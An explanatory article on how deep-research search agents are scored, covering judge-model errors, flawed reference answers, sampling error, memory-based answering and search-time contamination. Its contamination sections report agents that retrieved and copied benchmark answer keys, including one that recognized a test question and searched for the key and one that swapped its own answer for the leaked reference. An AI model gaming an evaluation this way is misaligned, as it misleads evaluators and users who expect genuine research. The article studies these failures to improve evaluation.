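When people re-mark answers that a judge model has already marked, they typically disagree with it on 7% to 12% of them. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents' memory, at least two people marked each of 300 answers. The judge, Qwen3-32B, agreed with them on 92.7% and got 22 wrong. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a test of little-known facts with three possible verdicts, GPT-5.6-Sol agreed with people on 90.1% to 93.4% of answers, depending on which of four models had written them. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) found 88.3% agreement on questions about statutes.

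These tests are quite different from BrowseComp. A judge should find it easier to match a single name than a legal explanation, so disagreement on BrowseComp is probably lower, but few figures have been published. *ContextBudget* reports that the BrowseComp-Plus team found judge verdicts close to human ones, and that two judges with the same prompt differed by less than 1%. This agreement between judges is weak evidence of reliability, because two judges that follow the same instructions and see the same reference answer can easily make the same mistakes.

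Whether a judge is too strict or too generous matters as much as how often it is wrong. In *Beyond Case Law*, people accepted 72.0% of the answers and the judge accepted 62.1%. The judge rejected 10.8% of all answers even though people had accepted them, often because an answer was correct but not specific enough. It accepted 0.9% that people had rejected. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, the judge was slightly too generous. Its scores for fully correct answers averaged 1.4 points higher than the human scores, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

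Two markers who accept most answers will often agree by chance, so raw agreement also needs a baseline. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for chance, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The figures in *Beyond Case Law* give a kappa of about 0.74 between the judge and people, while two of its authors who marked answers independently reached 0.88, so the judge was noticeably less reliable than a second person in that test. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) applied the same idea on a larger scale, comparing 54 judge models with three human annotators for each of 1,994 answers.

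For graded scores, a high correlation can hide a consistent bias. *VeriWeb* had people re-mark 50 responses, ten from each of five score bands. Their scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the judge's, and 92% were within two points. But people put 26 of the 50 responses in a higher band than the judge did, and the other 24 in the same band. Nearly all of the 26 were middling answers. Repeating the judge's marking eight times typically moved the average completion rate by less than half a point, and switching to a second judge model lowered it by about one point. Repeats like these show that a judge is consistent, but it can still be too strict.

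### Faults in the reference answer

Even a perfect judge can mark an answer incorrectly if the reference answer is wrong, out of date, or only one of several valid answers.

While marking their own agents' answers, Chen, Yuan and colleagues came across eight BrowseComp questions where the reference answer was misspelled or an agent had given a legitimate alternative. Two of the references misspell a person's name. Four more cases involve longer or alternative names for the same thing, one involves quotation marks, and one has a second valid answer. The answer to that last question is an actor who, among other things, "went to a school" founded in the 1940s. Matthew Modine fits because he attended an acting studio founded in 1949, but the reference answer is a different actor. The team counted all eight alternatives as correct, though another team that sticks to the published answers might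 not.

The eight questions found to be faulty are 0.6% of the 1,266, but nobody checked the rest systematically, so the true share is probably higher. The evidence for BrowseComp-Plus is more reassuring. Annotators reviewed every question that GPT-4.1 got wrong even when given all the evidence documents. They confirmed that the documents supported the reference answers and that the errors came from the model's reasoning.

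Audits in other fields have found higher rates. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a test on Islamic scholarship, used early model runs to flag 462 suspicious questions for expert review. The experts corrected 112 of them, or 3.2% of the whole set, and in 78 cases they clarified, completed or corrected the reference answer. They didn't review the unflagged questions. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examined a tax test whose reference answers came from a program, which had left out a rule that a certain amount can't fall below zero. Restoring the rule changed 27 of 300 reference answers. Deep-research tests mostly have hand-written answers, so a single bug is unlikely to make so many answers wrong, but automatically generated training questions could be vulnerable.

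Finding a second valid answer takes a deliberate search, as it did for BrowseComp-ZH. Gupta and colleagues had three reviewers research each DeepSearchQA question without seeing the reference answer. When a reviewer's answer differed from the reference, the team corrected the reference, judged the reviewer mistaken, or dropped the question as ambiguous. They also tied questions to fixed sources, such as a particular year's census, to keep the answers from changing. Websites may still revise their figures or disappear, so the team expects to need to review the set periodically.

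### What marking errors do to a score

Let p be an agent's true accuracy, a the share of right answers that the marker accepts, and b the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The observed accuracy has two parts: the right answers that pass, ap, and the wrong answers that pass, b(1 − p). Together they give

observed accuracy = b + (a − b)p

Suppose a judge accepts 97% of right answers and 4% of wrong ones. The last column uses the *Beyond Case Law* judge, which accepted roughly 85% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones.

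| True accuracy | Observed with a = 0.97, b = 0.04 | Observed with a = 0.85, b = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.3% | 11.2% |
| 60% | 59.8% | 52.2% |
| 90% | 87.7% | 76.8% |

The first judge scores weak agents too high and strong agents too low. Near 60% true accuracy, the two kinds of error almost cancel out, so a score can be nearly right even though many individual marks are wrong. At 10% true accuracy, the agent scores 13.3%, and 3.6 of those points, more than a quarter, come from wrong answers marked correct. Crediting wrong answers is also a problem if a developer uses the marks as a training reward.

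The formula also implies that even a perfect agent can't score above a. One system has a reported score of 93.3% on BrowseComp, so its judge can't have been rejecting 15% of right answers. Faulty reference answers lower the maximum score too, since a right answer that contradicts the reference counts as wrong.

An evaluator who knows a and b can calculate the true accuracy as (observed − b)/(a − b). With the first judge, an observed accuracy of 92% would mean a true accuracy of 94.6%. When comparing two agents, this correction only works if a and b are the same for both. They may differ, because the answer may be harder to extract from one agent's rambling conclusion than from another's single line.

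### Sampling error and repeated runs

A test is a sample of the questions that its makers might have written, so a score is partly luck. The usual 95% margin for an accuracy p on n questions is

± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 90% on BrowseComp's 1,266 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. For a score of 50% on a 335-question test, the margin is 5.4 points. It is about 6.5 points on the 200-question subset that Chen, Yuan and colleagues used to compare training stages. Their second stage scored 1.5 points higher than the first, a difference of three questions, and they say this doesn't establish statistical significance. The margin for a difference between two agents is generally smaller when both answer the same questions, because neither gets an easier set.

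Repeating a test averages out random variation between runs. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists five runs for a set of 40 science problems, but one for a 1,000-question exam. However, more runs can't make up for a small number of questions, since the 40 problems may happen to suit one model.

Evaluators report repeated runs in different ways. For WideSearch, the standard protocol is four runs. *Avg@4* is the average score, *Max@4* takes the best score on each question, and *Pass@4* is the share of questions that the agent solved at least once. The general form, *pass@k*, counts a question as solved if any of k runs gets it right. If an agent solves a question with probability q on each independent run, its chance of solving it at least once is

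1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

Gupta and colleagues report that the share of fully correct answers on DeepSearchQA rose from 67.2% with one sample to 74.5% with two and 85.7% with eight. They don't explain how they scored multiple samples, but they probably counted a question as correct if at least one sample was fully correct. If every question had the same 67.2% chance of being answered correctly, two samples would reach 89%. The smaller increase suggests that the agent solves some questions nearly every time and others hardly ever.

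Pass@k counts a question as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. A user who gets eight different answers can't check them against a reference answer to find the right one, so the average score across attempts is closer to what the user experiences.

Retries can also be part of the system. In the main results for *Bathys*, the model checks its own run for logic and evidence, and tries again if the run fails. The first answer that passes counts. This is a fair way to build an agent, since the model never sees the reference answer. On BrowseComp-ZH's 289 questions, these retries raised the 27-billion-parameter model's score from 72.0% to 78.2%. But they make it hard to interpret a comparison with an agent that had only one try.

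### The same model with a different score

Much larger differences come from the software around the model. In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) used their own set-up to run other teams' agents. Agents-A1, an open model with a published BrowseComp score of 75.5%, scored 63.4% in this set-up, and 58.3% once they blocked pages that leaked the test's answers. On the 100 questions of xbench-DeepSearch-2510, they measured 68% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while the *Bathys* comparison lists 90% from published results. Sampling error alone is very unlikely to explain the 22-point gap.

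Both figures may be correct, because the score depends on the search tool, the number of steps, the time limit, how the program shortens a long history, the retry rule and the judge. A developer normally picks settings that suit its own model. An outside team picks settings that suit its experiment, so it may underestimate an agent that depends on particular software, as Agents-A1 perhaps does. Chen, Yuan and colleagues therefore treat their scores as measurements of a model together with its software, and consider comparisons meaningful only when everything else stays fixed. Most of the competing scores in their own main table come from other teams' reports, so the table doesn't meet that condition.

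## Does a correct answer show that the agent searched?

Even perfect answer scoring doesn't show whether an agent found its answer on the web, as in run A of the museum example, or remembered it, as in run B.

*LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) examines how often agents rely on memory. It first removes the agents' tools, then removes the useful documents, and finally traces where the agents' queries came from. It concludes that agents mostly guess an answer from memory and search to confirm it, a habit it calls *intrinsic knowledge dependence*. The first experiment clearly shows that models can answer many questions on older tests from memory, but the other two are harder to interpret.

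### Answering without tools

*Closed-book accuracy* is the share of questions a model answers correctly with all tools removed. *LiveBrowseComp* measured it for six models on BrowseComp, BrowseComp-ZH, GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. A question counted as correct if any of the model's four attempts was right. Scores averaged 38.9% and ranged from 20.4% to 62.0%, with the highest from Kimi K2.6 on BrowseComp-ZH. MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% on BrowseComp. Closed-book scores on BrowseComp-Plus were similar, although *DeepStress* (2026), which uses the same questions, assumes that models can't answer them without documents.

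A single attempt would probably score lower. If MiniMax M2.5 had the same chance q of answering each BrowseComp question correctly on one attempt, its chance of at least one correct answer in four attempts would be 1 − (1 − q)⁴. Setting this equal to 0.445 gives q ≈ 14%. If it instead always answered the same 44.5% of questions correctly and never the others, one attempt would also score 44.5%. Its single-attempt accuracy lies between these two figures, and even 14% is high for a test of web research.

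Closed-book scores can also change which model looks like the better searcher. With tools and four attempts, MiniMax M2.5 solved 73.0% of BrowseComp and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 69.8%. Without tools, they solved 44.5% and 20.4%. If both models could still solve with tools every question they had solved without them, then tools let MiniMax M2.5 solve 51% of the questions it had missed (28.5 of 55.5 points) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solve 62% (49.4 of 79.6 points). DeepSeek-V4-Pro may therefore have been better at finding answers it didn't already know, despite its lower total.

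A model may answer correctly without searching because its training data included the facts behind the clues or a leaked copy of the test's answers, and the correct answer alone doesn't show which.

Models can also answer many older multi-hop questions from memory. In *Think Big, Search Small*, Cai, Zhao and Li (2026) started with 4,125 such questions and dropped the 256 that their main agent had answered without searching. Without retrieval, a DeepSeek model still exactly matched the reference answer on 36.7% of the remaining 3,869 questions, and Qwen3-32B did so on 18.6%. A search in the trace is therefore poor evidence that the agent needed to search.

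Cai and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, working as a single agent with search, gave exactly matching answers to 37.2% of the same questions. They don't specify which DeepSeek model they ran without retrieval. If it was also V4-Flash, search added about half a percentage point, compared with nearly 13 points for Qwen3-32B. Exact matching is strict, so the real benefit to the DeepSeek model could be larger.

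Questions about obscure documents give lower scores. For *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), annotators wrote 2,250 questions on 800 PDF files. Six models that saw only the questions answered between 9.1% and 15.2% of them correctly, averaging 11.2%. The paper attributes about 3 points of that average to chance on yes/no and other two-option questions, and the other 8 to memory. Those 8 points would also include lucky guesses at years or small numbers, so memory may account for somewhat less.

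### Removing the evidence

The second experiment in *LiveBrowseComp* used BrowseComp-Plus, which labels the useful documents for every question. *LiveBrowseComp* deleted the evidence and gold documents from the search index and left the irrelevant pages and hard negatives. Agents could search as usual but could no longer find support for the right answer. The scores again allow four attempts.

| Model | No tools | Search with the evidence removed | Difference in points |
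|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% | −36.5 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% | −23.2 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% | −13.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% | −15.5 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% | −13.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% | −16.9 |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% | −19.9 |

Every model did worse with a useless search engine than with none. Once they searched, models on average gave a wrong answer or no answer to at least three-quarters of the questions they could answer from memory. The team argues that a robust agent would have ignored the unhelpful pages and kept its plausible answer.

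It isn't obvious that an agent should give a memorized answer that its searches didn't confirm. Suppose the agent in run B has memorized that the museum opened in 1974, but twenty searches find no page that mentions the museum. It gets the mark if it answers "1974" and nothing if it replies that it couldn't confirm a date, although many users would prefer that reply to an unsupported year. The judge in the LiveBrowseComp experiments marks a response with no exact answer as wrong, and the paper doesn't report how many responses were of this kind. The 6.2% average therefore doesn't distinguish an agent that sensibly withheld its answer from one that replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

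The instructions also differed between the two conditions. The closed-book prompt told models to commit to their best answer and to make an educated guess when uncertain. The default search prompt told them to avoid "unsupported speculation" and to answer once they had collected sufficient information. Only agents that reached 250 steps or filled their context were ordered to answer. The two Kimi models had their own prompt and their scores still fell by 17 and 23 points, so the default wording can't explain their results.

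Such an instruction can change scores considerably. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) ran a similar experiment and counted withheld answers separately. They used 257 questions that people had typed into Google and 300 from HotpotQA. For each question they removed the supporting articles from a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages and checked that nothing the agent retrieved contained the answer. They ran Claude Opus 5.5 with and without an instruction to answer "unknown" if it had no supporting evidence.

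| Questions | Instruction | Withheld | Right, from memory | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google queries | None | 0.4% | 41.6% | 52.9% |
| Google queries | Answer "unknown" without evidence | 21.4% | 22.2% | 50.6% |
| HotpotQA | None | 2.0% | 41.3% | 49.7% |
| HotpotQA | Answer "unknown" without evidence | 20.0% | 29.0% | 44.0% |

Some runs ended without an answer, so the rows don't add up to 100%. On the Google queries, the instruction cut right answers by 19 points and wrong answers by only 2. An instruction can therefore cause a drop about as large as the average drop in the LiveBrowseComp experiment, even if nothing the agent read misled it.

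However, Opus 5.5 almost never withheld an answer unless it was told to. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) found that the smaller models it tested withheld answers only 5 to 10 points more often when the key evidence was missing than when it was available. Sensible caution is therefore unlikely to explain all of the LiveBrowseComp drop.

Some agents probably did abandon correct answers. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) calls this *parametric memory suppression* and measures it question by question:

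suppression rate = (questions right without documents but wrong with retrieval) / (questions right without documents)

The paper suggests that some models favour any text they are given over what they know, and that conflicting passages can make a model doubt a correct answer. An evaluator applying this measure to the LiveBrowseComp experiment would also have to separate withheld answers from wrong ones. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) does this by recording abstentions as a separate outcome in its BrowseComp-Plus experiments, which give agents a correct hint, a wrong hint or no hint.

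### Where the queries come from

In its third experiment, *LiveBrowseComp* identified where the key information in each search query had first appeared. A query was *model-originated* if the information first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and *retrieval-originated* if it first appeared in a search result. More than half of every model's queries were model-originated, and the share passed 60% in the later rounds.

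Neither category covers queries based on clues in the question. In the shipyard example, a sensible first query is about a ship's cook who founded a brass band, and those clues come from the question. The paper doesn't explain how the team handled such queries or how it decided which information in a query was key.

*Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of 14 million search requests, uses a simpler measure. It takes the words that are new in a query and calculates what share of them appeared in earlier search results:

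traceable share = (new words found in earlier results) / (all new words in the query)

Suppose the first shipyard query is "brass band founder ship's cook" and its results mention Olsen but no ferry. If the next query is "Olsen cook ferry", the new words are "Olsen" and "ferry", and the traceable share is one half because only "Olsen" appears in the results. This measure is easy to reproduce, but it has the same flaw, since it counts "ferry" as untraceable even though the word came from the question, not memory. It also can't prove that the agent took "Olsen" from the results, since the model might have known the name already.

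LiveBrowseComp also measured how often agents used the pages they retrieved that supported the answer. It counted a page as used if its evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within three rounds. The four models compared used between 24.7% and 32.2% of such pages. This is more worrying than the origin of the queries, because these agents had already retrieved the evidence. The figures may be somewhat too low, since an agent that retrieves the same fact twice need not repeat it.

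### Guessing first and checking afterwards

A query that starts from a guess can be sound research if the agent checks the guess and is willing to drop it. If an agent suspects Harsund from the start and then confirms that the yard meets both conditions, its answer is as well supported as that of an agent that discovered Harsund on the web. Run B's weakness was in how it checked its guess.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Before Committing*, provide some evidence on when guessing helps. On a sample of BrowseComp questions, they had GPT-4.1 label each of the agent's queries as either an investigation of a specific candidate or a broad search, and they measured how often the agent changed direction. Runs that investigated specific candidates but rarely changed direction succeeded 25% of the time, and runs that changed direction often but had no specific candidates succeeded 26%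 of the time. Runs that did both had the highest success rate. These figures describe how agents use a guess, which could have come from memory or from a web page.

Zhou and colleagues then built a system that guesses deliberately. Before searching, the model can propose up to five hypotheses. A separate branch investigates each one, and the model then compares their evidence. On a small subset of BrowseComp, this raised Qwen3.5-122B's accuracy from 46.7% to 60.0%. Most of the gain seems to come from making several attempts, because running the ordinary agent five times and taking its most confident answer gave 58.3%. The scores are all multiples of one-sixtieth, so the subset probably has 60 questions and the two methods differ by one. The result is still hard to reconcile with the view that starting from the model's own guesses is a failure, since the system does this by design and performs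 at least as well as the ordinary agent.

A developer who wants to know how an agent handles unfamiliar subjects still has reason to object to answers that rely on memory. Guessing an answer and then checking it works only if the guesses are sometimes right, and on a new or obscure subject the agent may have no knowledge to base a guess on.

### Questions about recent facts

*LiveBrowseComp* uses 335 newly written questions to measure how agents search when they can't rely on memory. The team collected events from six regularly updated databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports results and earthquakes. They kept events whose core facts were less than 90 days old, then removed well-known ones, because models may learn about major news quickly through later training. The measure of obscurity depended on the source. Films, for example, scored higher if they had low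 popularity, few votes and no box-office revenue. For news, the filter cut 459,000 articles to about 1,000.

Annotators turned these events into questions with several clues, at least one of which depended on a recent fact. The answer to one question is an eight-minute film from March 2026. The clues include its production company, which is named after a budgeting method that starts every cycle from zero, and its director, who also plays the lead.

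Other people then reviewed the questions by following the evidence to check the answer and looking for second valid answers among the results of 32 agent runs per question. Three annotators tried to solve each question, and the team dropped it if any of them succeeded within 30 minutes. Reviewers also looked for older pages that could replace the recent ones. If older pages could replace all the recent ones, the question didn't depend on recent facts, and the team removed it.

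Without tools, all 11 models scored below 2% on the new test. With tools, their average accuracy over four attempts ranged from 28.0% for MiniMax M2.5 to 43.2% for GPT 5.4, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper describes the drop as roughly 25 to 40 points, but the scores in its table give drops of 14 to 36 points, with an average of 29. BrowseComp had a cluster of questions that agents answered within a few turns. This cluster largely disappeared on the new test, as one would expect if agents had been confirming remembered answers on BrowseComp.

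Memory doesn't explain the whole drop, though. If it did, the models with the best closed-book scores should have lost the most. MiniMax M2.5 had by far the highest closed-book score of the six models in the evidence-removal experiment, but it lost 32 points, while GLM 5.1 lost 34 with a closed-book score about half as high.

The new questions might be harder. To test this, the team had a separate group of people work on both sets with ordinary web search. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones. This check is useful, but it mainly compares the questions that people can solve. Every model scored above 50% on BrowseComp, so the models must have solved many questions that most people couldn't. The human results can't show whether the hardest questions in the two sets are equally hard.

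The paper also argues that scores on older tests no longer reliably predict how models rank. Its main example is DeepSeek-V3.2, which came last on BrowseComp with 51.4% but beat several higher-ranked models on the new questions. However, its scores on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH (65.0%) are identical to the published scores that *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) quotes for the same model, so they may come from DeepSeek's set-up rather than the one the LiveBrowseComp team says it used for every model. The rankings also remain fairly similar overall. The same three models lead BrowseComp and the new test, and the rank correlation between these two tests is 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH.

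Wang and colleagues built a second test of recent knowledge, with 400 English and 400 Chinese questions that a program generated from web pages. The answers depend on facts from 2026. Without tools, 12 models scored between 0% and 9.0% in English and between 1.2% and 14.0% in Chinese. The best model with tools, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 46.2% in English and 38.3% in Chinese. The scores are low partly because the team discarded any question that all six of their trial models could answer.

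The closed-book scores on this test also show that a right answer without tools doesn't have to come from memory. DeepSeek-V3.2 dates from 2025, so it can't have learned facts from 2026, but it still answered 6.3% of the English questions and 10.3% of the Chinese ones correctly. It may have guessed, or worked out the answers from older facts. It also wrote the questions, which may have helped it guess better than most models would.

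### Why a fresh test ages

A question about recent facts is new to models only until developers train them on those facts. Training data that includes web pages from the summer of 2026 could cover the eight-minute film. The obscurity filter makes this less likely, but large training sets include obscure pages too. Both teams also published their questions, so later models may learn the answers directly. The result of under 2% therefore applies only to the 11 models in the LiveBrowseComp experiments, and evaluators have to measure closed-book accuracy again for newer models.

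Correct answers can also change. LiveBrowseComp removed questions whose answers might change within 90 days, but a longer-lived test needs answers that stay the same for years. Its archived versions help others reproduce a result, but the questions in them stay fixed while models continue to learn.

Wang and colleagues plan to update their test once a year. Each time, they will give the questions to the strongest current models without tools, remove those that most models answer correctly, and generate new ones from more recent pages. The first version took about 40,000 hours of GPU time, and they consider more frequent updates too expensive. Replacing questions also makes scores from different years hard to compare, since a lower score could mean a weaker agent or harder questions. Evaluators could distinguish between the two by running older agents on each new version.

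## What happens when the test's own answers are on the web?

In the museum example, the agent in run D found a leaked list of the test's answers and copied the year. This is an example of *search-time contamination*, in which an agent retrieves the test's own questions or answers during the test. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) gave the first formal account of it in *Search-Time Data Contamination*.

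Search-time contamination occurs when an agent finds a test's answers only by searching, so it disappears without the tools. In the older problem of training-data contamination, a model learns the answers before the test and can recall them without any tools. Search-time contamination can also affect a question written after the model's training ended, as soon as someone posts the question and its answer online.

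### The first measurements

Han and colleagues ran three Perplexity agents on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They logged every source the agents retrieved and checked those sources for copies of the tests on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. The agents retrieved such a copy for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1% in SimpleQA and 2% to 4% in GPQA. In one run, the agent saw that the reference answer differed from its own calculation and submitted the reference answer.

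Accuracy on the contaminated questions fell by about 15% when they were re-run with Hugging Face blocked. This lowers accuracy on the whole of Humanity's Last Exam by at most half a percentage point.

The true rates were probably higher, because the check recognized only Hugging Face addresses that contained the test's name. Scores on two of the tests also fell when Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before the tests were released. Newer pages may have raised scores by repeating the tests' answers or by providing legitimate new information.

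### Three levels of leakage

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked beyond a single site. (They are a different team from the makers of EvoBrowseComp.) They chose six medical tests because exam-preparation sites, flashcard sites and forums copy medical questions widely. They distinguish three levels of leakage:

- *Benchmark metadata leakage* means that a search returns a link to the test itself or to a site that often hosts test questions. A program compares each link with a list of site names and keywords.
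- *Question-context leakage* means that the agent retrieves the question's wording, or the passage it came from, without the answer. A program finds the longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question and divides its length by the length of the question.
- *Explicit answer leakage* means that the agent retrieves the question and its answer together. A judge model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, looks for long verbatim stretches of the question paired with the correct answer. A similar question about a different patient doesn't count.

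Human checks suggest that the judge model rarely reports a leak where there is none, but it misses some real leaks. About 95% of the explicit leaks it reported on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, were real. On part of a smaller test, Medbullets, every leak it reported was real, but it detected only 83% of the actual leaks.

The first level is much looser. Its keywords include "test" and "question", so the address of a page about blood tests could trigger it. A search engine may also return a suspicious link for an ordinary query, so the link doesn't show that the agent was looking for the answers.

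Wang and colleagues mainly tested Tongyi DeepResearch, because they could read its whole trajectory. The percentages in the third column below are calculated from their counts.

| Test | Questions | Explicit answer leak | Accuracy without a suspicious link | Accuracy with a suspicious link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 92.8% | 88.0% |
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 7.7% | 94.2% | 95.7% |
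| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 37.6% | 45.0% |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 2.0% | 20.8% | 29.2% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 74.4% | 80.0% |

MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, leaked the most. Agents also found leaked answers to MedXpertQA and HLE-149 (biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam), even though both date from 2025.

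### Why contaminated and clean questions aren't comparable

Wang and colleagues report that contamination can raise a score by up to 4%, citing HLE-149 as the example. The figure appears to be the difference between the agent's scores on all 149 questions (24.8%) and on the 77 questions without a suspicious link (20.8%). This difference measures the effect of contamination only if both groups of questions are equally hard, which the team assumes.

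The agent retrieved an explicit answer to three of the 149 questions, so those leaks raised its score by at most about two percentage points. The rest of the difference comes from questions where the agent saw a suspicious link but, as far as the judge could tell, no answer. Those questions may simply have been easier.

On MedQA, the agent did worse on questions with a suspicious link, probably because agents search longer on hard questions and so have more chances to come across a leak. The same comparison would suggest that contamination lowers scores, even if leaks help the agent. Suppose an agent would normally get 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, and it finds leaks only on the hard ones. If the leaks raise its accuracy there to 85%, it still scores ten points lower on the contaminated questions than on the clean ones.

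Han and colleagues found that scores on GPQA were no higher on contaminated questions than on clean ones. They saw the effect of contamination on Perplexity's deep-research agent only when they blocked Hugging Face and re-ran the same questions.

Wang and colleagues' turn-by-turn analysis also compares the agent's tentative answer at the turn when a leak appears with its answer to the same question one turn later. On MedQA, explicit leaks appeared in 39 turns. The tentative answer was right in 7.7% of them before the agent had used the leak and in 89.7% one turn later. For suspicious links, accuracy fell from 48.4% to 30.9%, so a link alone evidently didn't help.

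They also fitted a Cox model, a method from medical statistics that estimates how various factors change the rate at which an event occurs. Here the event is the agent's first correct answer:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁(t) + β₂x₂(t) + β₃x₃(t))

h(t) is the rate at which runs reach a correct answer at turn t, among runs that haven't reached one yet, and h₀(t) is that rate without any leakage. Each x stands for one level of leakage and changes from 0 to 1 once that level has occurred. The factor for explicit leakage, exp(β₃), was 4.2 on MedQA and ranged from 2.2 to 8.9 across the six tests. For suspicious links, the factor was below 1 on five of the six.

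The turn data are good evidence that the agent used the leaked answers, but the jump from 7.7% to 89.7% exaggerates their effect on the final score. A turn without a tentative answer counts as wrong, so some early turns may be marked wrong only because the agent hadn't answered yet. The agent also scored 89.0% on MedQA with web search switched off, so it would probably have answered most of the leaked questions correctly anyway.

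Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, controlled whether the answer leaked. They gave three models the same HotpotQA questions with a planted source that contained either the right answer or a wrong answer of the same type. The models scored 19.1 to 25.9 points higher when the source contained the right answer. That gap includes any harm done by the wrong answer, and the models were small and old by 2026 standards.

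They also found that leaks can hide a difference between two models. Without a planted source, Qwen2.5-32B scored 5.0 points higher than Qwen2.5-14B. When both could retrieve the right answer, the lead disappeared.

### When the score barely changes

The effect of leaks on a test score depends on how common they are and how much they help:

inflation = λ × (accuracy with the leak − accuracy without it)

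λ is the share of questions with a leak, and both accuracies refer to those questions. Pang and colleagues measured all three quantities by running open agents on BrowseComp with and without leak blocking. They counted a run as contaminated only if its searches or page visits matched known patterns and a judge model confirmed that the returned text closely matched the question.

| Agent | Contaminated runs | Accuracy on those questions, leaks open | Accuracy on those questions, leaks blocked | Drop in total score |
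|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 0.5 points |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 0.1 points |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 0.6 points |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 2.7 points |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 5.1 points |

Apodex-mini had more contaminated runs than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but its score fell less when Pang and colleagues blocked the leaks, because it could answer most of the affected questions without them.

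Gemini Deep Research is a more extreme case. Wang and colleagues ran it on 100 MedQA questions, and for 60 of them it visited a page that contained both the question and the answer. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so all its searching, including those visits, added only two points. A reader couldn't tell from the two scores that the agent had opened a page with the answer in most of its runs.

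In March 2026, Anthropic corrected the BrowseComp scores it had published for Claude Opus 4.6 a month earlier. An improved detection system had flagged 11 answers from the multi-agent version as "unintended solutions". In some runs, the model had obtained the test's answer key. Anthropic blocked the leaks and re-ran the 11 questions, and 8 of the new answers were still correct. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, a loss of three questions out of 1,266. The margin of sampling error for such a score is about 1.9 points.

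Anthropic was stricter with the single-agent score, marking three newly flagged answers as wrong without re-running the questions, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Under that rule, the multi-agent score would have fallen to 85.9%. Anthropic similarly marked nine of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers as wrong, lowering its single-agent score from 74.72% to 74.01%. Re-running a question gives a better estimate of how well an agent can search, but marking the answer wrong makes more sense if the evaluator wants to penalize how the agent got it.

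A quarter of a point hardly matters when comparing agents, but it matters that a model obtained the answer key. Someone who asks an agent to check a published figure independently needs to know whether it will do the research or copy the figure from wherever it appears. Pang and colleagues describe a run in which the agent had already found the answer in independent sources, then recognized the question as part of a benchmark and looked for the answer key. The leak may not have affected that run's score.

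### Remedies and their costs

A *blocklist* is the easiest remedy. Pang and colleagues block sites that host test data and any address containing a test's name, and they filter search queries and results in the same way. This can also remove legitimate sources, because sites such as GitHub contain much that is unrelated to tests. A blocklist also covers only the leaks its makers anticipated. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which tests whether agents can build cheap solutions to large workloads, used an extensive blocklist and also had a judge model audit all 60 runs.

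For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic also blocked known sources and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review every transcript, with people checking the ones it flagged. An improved version of the system later found three more cases. Limiting searches by date is not a reliable substitute. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) recommend stronger safeguards or frozen, time-stamped copies of the web.

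*Private questions* keep the answers off the web, at least initially. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes hidden test data as expensive to maintain and increasingly fragile. Outsiders also can't check hidden reference answers for errors. Requiring users to request access works poorly. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA do this on Hugging Face, but Han and colleagues found that other users had uploaded open copies. Some had also removed the *canary string*, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the test in their training data and exclude it.

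A fixed collection of documents, such as the one in BrowseComp-Plus, prevents the agent from reaching leaked answers on the live web, but it takes a lot of preparation and makes the search less realistic. *UniACE* (2026) moved BrowseComp to a local collection. It reused the BrowseComp-Plus material, then had to use agents built on Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 to recover evidence for the remaining questions, some of whose original pages had expired.

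A curated collection can also contain the source of the test. Valyu, a commercial agent that relies on curated sources, had no leaks on 100 MedQA questions. But Wang and colleagues then found contamination when they gave it 100 questions from PubMedQA, a test based on abstracts in the medical database PubMed. Their appendix lists 65 contaminated questions, while their main text gives the rate as 78%.

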